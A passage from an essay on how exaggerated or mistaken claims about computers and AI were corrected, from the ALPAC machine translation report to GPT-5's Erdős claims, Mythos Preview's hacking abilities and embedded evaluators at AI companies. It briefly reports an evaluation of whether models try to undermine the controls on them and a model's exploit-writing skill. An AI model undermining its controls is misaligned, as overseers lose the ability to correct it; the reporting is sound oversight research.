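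Lee did not assume that this result would hold in the future. He suspected that non-technical people might react differently to programs that adapted to them and held a conversation. Weizenbaum was writing ELIZA on that same MIT system at about that time, and its users soon showed that Lee was right to be cautious. Today's chatbots are much more adaptive and conversational, and in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used ChatGPT more often were also more inclined to credit it with experiences.

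Using AI directly corrects some mistakes. Anyone who doubts that a computer can write a sonnet can ask for one and read it, which no reader of Jefferson's lecture could do. People now very likely know more about what AI can do with the tasks they give it themselves than the public of 1963 knew about computers.

Using the machine is a much worse guide to things a single conversation doesn't reveal, such as how often its answers are wrong, how well its ability extends to other work, or whether it saves time. Even the experienced programmers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time, so there is little reason to expect casual users to judge better.

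Experience also goes out of date. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after catching one inventing a reference has only used a machine far weaker than today's, and may be more confident in a wrong opinion than someone who has only read the news.

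## How the errors were corrected, and where correction failed

In the 1940s and 1950s, hardly anyone who read about an electronic brain could try one, so readers depended on others to correct the newspapers. Somebody usually tried, but the people who knew a machine best had often built it or hoped to sell it. Corrections from people with nothing to sell came later or reached few readers.

| Correction | Access to the machine | Independence | Delay | Accuracy |
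|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army press release on ENIAC, 1946 | Complete | None | None | Right about creative thought, wrong about set-up time and weather |
| Hartree's letter to The Times, 1946 | He had run a problem on ENIAC | Good, though he was promoting computers in Britain | A week after Mountbatten's speech | Right about existing machines |
| Macdonald's article on the translation program, 1954 | He had the rules and a worked example | Fair, in a magazine for the computer trade | About a month | Right about the program, too hopeful about later ones |
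| Bar-Hillel's attack on automatic translation, 1960 | He knew the research groups | Good, though he had given up on the goal | Six years | Right about the programs of 1960, wrong about all "imaginable" ones |
| ALPAC's report on machine translation, 1966 | It examined output, costs and delays | Fair, since the agencies that had funded the research also paid for the inquiry | Twelve years | Right about existing systems, widely misread about future ones |

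Newspapers kept writing about electronic brains for years after Hartree's letter. Bar-Hillel at least reached a sponsor. He surveyed the American and British projects for the Office of Naval Research, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Report on the State of Machine Translation*.

An official inquiry could also demand figures from the agencies that used the machines. The automation commission of 1966 checked claims about jobs against national statistics, and that same year ALPAC published a similar test of machine translation.

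### The inquiry into machine translation

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, director of the National Science Foundation, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise his agency, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency. All three had supported machine translation for about a decade. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the new Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation.

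ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without any human translation or editing. Nobody could do this for general scientific writing. Georgetown tried in 1962, after eight years of work, but needed editors to repair the output. The edited translation took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation.

The practical choice was therefore between human translators and people who corrected machine translations. The committee's best evidence came from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where a computer translated about 100,000 Russian words every working day.

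| Method | Price per 1,000 words | What the price covered |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer with human editors | $36 (Russian words) | No overhead or equipment |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words) | No overhead |
| Outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) | Contractors' overhead |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words) | All overhead |

The last of these was a government service that sent work to part-time translators at home. Its low price looks even lower because it was based on the number of English words, and English needs words such as "the" and "of" that Russian does without. If 1,000 Russian words became 1,300 English ones, the service charged about $21 to translate them.

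Later summaries often state that machine translation cost twice as much as human translation, but that is roughly true only of the cheapest human service. Machine translation cost 9% more than the contractors and 10% less than the Air Force's own translators. The $36 figure for machine translation left out the computer, so the real cost was higher. Editing accounted for 31% of the $36, and putting the pages back together with their figures and equations accounted for another 40%.

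The computer's speed helped very little, as had been true of ENIAC when operators had to set it up for a single problem. An average document took 109 days to pass through the machine translation system, and an urgent one took 44. Contractors needed about 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words, so they were faster than the system's average on anything shorter than about 34,000 words. The Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. In ALPAC's trial, correcting the machine's output took as long as translating from scratch, though the translators said they would do the correcting for less money.

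To measure translation quality, the American Institutes for Research compared how well people read Russian documents translated by humans, by machine, and by machine with an editor's corrections.

| Compared with a human translation | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
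| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of passages from a Russian article on space biology. One system gave several possible translations for many words, such as "onion/bow". The Air Force's system produced "cages of different fabrics" for cells of different tissues. A system descended from Georgetown's translated guinea pigs, whose Russian name means little sea pigs, as "the maritime piglets".

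### A solution without a shortage

The committee also found that the government had no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The US Employment Service had around 500 translators looking for work and no requests in Washington for a full-time one. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related research. ALPAC saw little sense in mechanising an industry of fewer than 5,000 people who were already short of work.

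This argument was sound for the government's existing needs, but it repeated the mistake of people who estimated the demand for computers by counting the calculations that clerks already did. ALPAC knew that one programme of free translations had five times more requests than it could meet, and dismissed this on the grounds that people will take almost any amount of something free. But a good enough machine makes translation nearly free. In 2016 Google reported that its service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, most of which nobody would have paid a translator to translate. This volume was about a million times the Air Force computer's daily output.

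### What ALPAC recommended, and what happened to the money

The committee recommended spending on computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, and on better translation by people, including machine aids for translators. It wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translations from it.

ALPAC had good evidence for such aids. At a West German military agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of each document's technical terms and their German equivalents. In a small trial, translators without the list took 66% longer on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors.

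Some officials foresaw that people would misread the report. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed it, wrote in a letter printed at the front that they feared it might end support for computational linguistics as well. Pierce had therefore written a separate statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for that research, more than the average of $2 million a year that the government had been spending on machine translation.

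A 2008 defence of the ALPAC report, *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*, takes its title from the report's passage comparing computational linguistics with particle physics. Its writer had also remembered the report mainly as an attack on machine translation, and had forgotten the positive half until rereading it.

In an abstract in *Machine Translation*, the historian Hutchins writes that the field lost most of its research funding in the decade after the report and revived in the 1980s. The 2008 defence repeats a common estimate that the loss lasted more than two decades in the United States.

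The ALPAC report probably gets too much blame or credit for the decline of machine translation research. When Nelson (1967) covered it in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. "The bloom is now off the rose," he wrote. The translation company Pangeanic also notes that research didn't stop suddenly in 1966, and cites a project that continued at Wayne State University. The report seems to have finished off a field that was already in trouble, as *Perceptrons* seems to have done with neural networks.

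### From "no prospect" to "hopeless"

The conclusion became stronger as people repeated it:

- No system in 1965 could produce useful translations of general scientific text without an editor. ALPAC had tests and samples to support this.
- There was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". This was the committee's judgement about the future.
- Machine translation was hopeless. This, according to Hutchins (1996), was the message that reached the public and other scientists.

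The word "predictable" limited ALPAC's claim to one about timing. The committee quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge. It also conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden success, though it considered one very unlikely. Readers who forgot these qualifications took a statement that nobody could give a date to mean that machine translation would never come.

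The committee had poor evidence of how fast the systems were improving, which it needed to know to judge their prospects. It printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is prepared from coal", beneath the four samples from the 1960s, and invited readers to notice that the older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins objected that this judged later systems against a showpiece.

His objection is right, although ALPAC did warn that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected" and that such results had been "deceptively encouraging". The comparison still made it look as if ten years of research had made the translations worse. The 1954 program, with its 250 dictionary entries, couldn't have translated the first sentence of the space biology article. The later systems translated whole passages of it, though badly, and readers could follow most of what such systems produced. If the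 committee had given the same unfamiliar article to systems from 1956, 1960 and 1964, it would almost certainly have seen progress.

ALPAC's judgement held up well as a short-term forecast, and it was good advice for officials deciding what to buy in 1967. A Canadian system was translating weather bulletins by 1977, but only because forecasters use a small vocabulary and repeat the same few kinds of sentence. For general text, according to Hutchins in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, research after 1966 turned towards systems that relied on human help and towards tools for translators. This was much what the committee had advised. The idea that computers would never translate well came more from the report's reputation than from the report itself.

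### Ten problems that were already solved

People now sometimes correct a false claim about AI within a weekend. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI were using GPT-5 to search the mathematical literature for solutions that the website had missed.

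eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all open for decades. He had changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which was false.

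Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which he had marked open because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted his post, and Fortune (2025) reported the correction on October 20.

Bloom could do this so quickly because he kept the list and anybody could read the papers. He didn't need access to GPT-5 or cooperation from OpenAI, whereas a critic of the 1954 demonstration would have needed Garvin's dictionary.

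Two days after Fortune's story, Olson (2025) overcorrected in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. She wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", and took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But by Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, including some that the person who kept the list didn't know about, which is useful. An executive's false claim about a model is also very weak evidence about what later models will do.

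Genuine solutions followed in less than three months, so the October correction was out of date by mid-January 2026. That month the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved Erdős problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another, "more or less autonomously". GPT-5.2 supplied the argument, and a system called Aristotle turned it into a proof that a computer could check. People helped by settling what Erdős's ambiguous wording meant and giving feedback on a first attempt, but nobody had found an earlier solution in print.

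### A jump in one skill

A claim about a model is harder to check when the public can't use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would get access, so that they could secure their own software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking tests and had caused no catastrophe.

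Nine weeks after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished finding flaws in software from writing exploits, which are programs that use a known flaw to break in. Anthropic had mentioned the two skills together.

The evidence of a jump was strong for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics went wrong partly because some published scores belonged to an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

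In its own tests, the British government's AI Security Institute had also found a significant improvement, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The evidence about finding flaws looked just as dramatic. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But the number of flaws found depends on two things:

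flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

May's figure was about 3.6 times the average. The organisations could have produced the same rise by searching 3.6 times as much with an older model that found flaws at the usual rate. They were searching more, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Nobody could tell from the public record how much of the rise was due to the new model.

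The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked its code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, though curl may also have had few left to find. Its reviewers thought the new model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves the people fixing them a lot of time.

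Wiblin also reconsidered his own coverage, an explainer video that his organisation, 80,000 Hours, had posted within days of the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on whether the model's abilities had been overstated. Epoch AI gave a more useful answer because it assessed each skill separately.

### Assessors inside the companies

There is very little public evidence about models that a company uses only internally. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving staff from METR, which measures time horizons, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and space in the office. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations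 for a similar programme.

| Assessor | Length of stay | What the company can hold back | What the assessor can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks for its first report | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed something, and whether METR's findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, with six staff | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |
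| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results about models used only internally | What access it asked for and didn't get, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

METR's first report under these terms shows what such access can achieve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement wasn't necessarily false, but it sounded more definite than Anthropic's own analysis, and nobody outside the company could have discovered that without such access.

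METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

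Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other companies build AI faster. Anthropic formally had more power over a review published two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The terms of that review let the company veto publication altogether, but it removed nothing. However, the review was based on a single internal document. The team for the November assessment saw much more, so Anthropic had more to remove.

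OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind the public knows least about, but it can't publish what it finds about that model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results.

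Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo's staff from publishing what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start one, but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

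In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

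### A regulator and a 98% claim

Regulators, unlike assessors and journalists, can force a company to stop making a false claim. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers would pay a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado concerns claims closer to the errors of the 1950s. Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Commission alleged that the program was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, little better than a coin toss if half the texts came from AI. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the Commission, the program's training had prepared it only for academic writing.

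The Commission announced a settlement in April 2025 and made it final in August. Workado paid no fine, but it may no longer advertise the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence. It also had to email customers about the settlement and report to the Commission for several years.

Such an order works well against a seller who puts a number in an advertisement. It would not have applied to the 1954 demonstration, because IBM truthfully gave the size of the vocabulary and left the audience to imagine the rest. It can also do little about an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong, or a newspaper that exaggerates one.

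### Faster corrections, less evidence in public

The biggest improvement since 1966, apart from speed, is that evaluators now give the same tests to one model after another. Epoch AI could estimate how far Mythos Preview was ahead of a trend, while ALPAC had only a showpiece from 1954 for comparison. A series of results doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since trends can change, but it makes a poor result much harder to mistake for a permanent limit. Olson's column shows that people still make this mistake when they react to a single failure.

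The public now sees less of the evidence about the most advanced systems, though. ALPAC published its costs, its test results and long samples from four working systems. Anyone could buy a copy for four dollars, read the samples and decide whether the committee was being fair. METR had far better access to Anthropic than most critics of early computers had to the machines, but its readers have to take many of its conclusions on trust.
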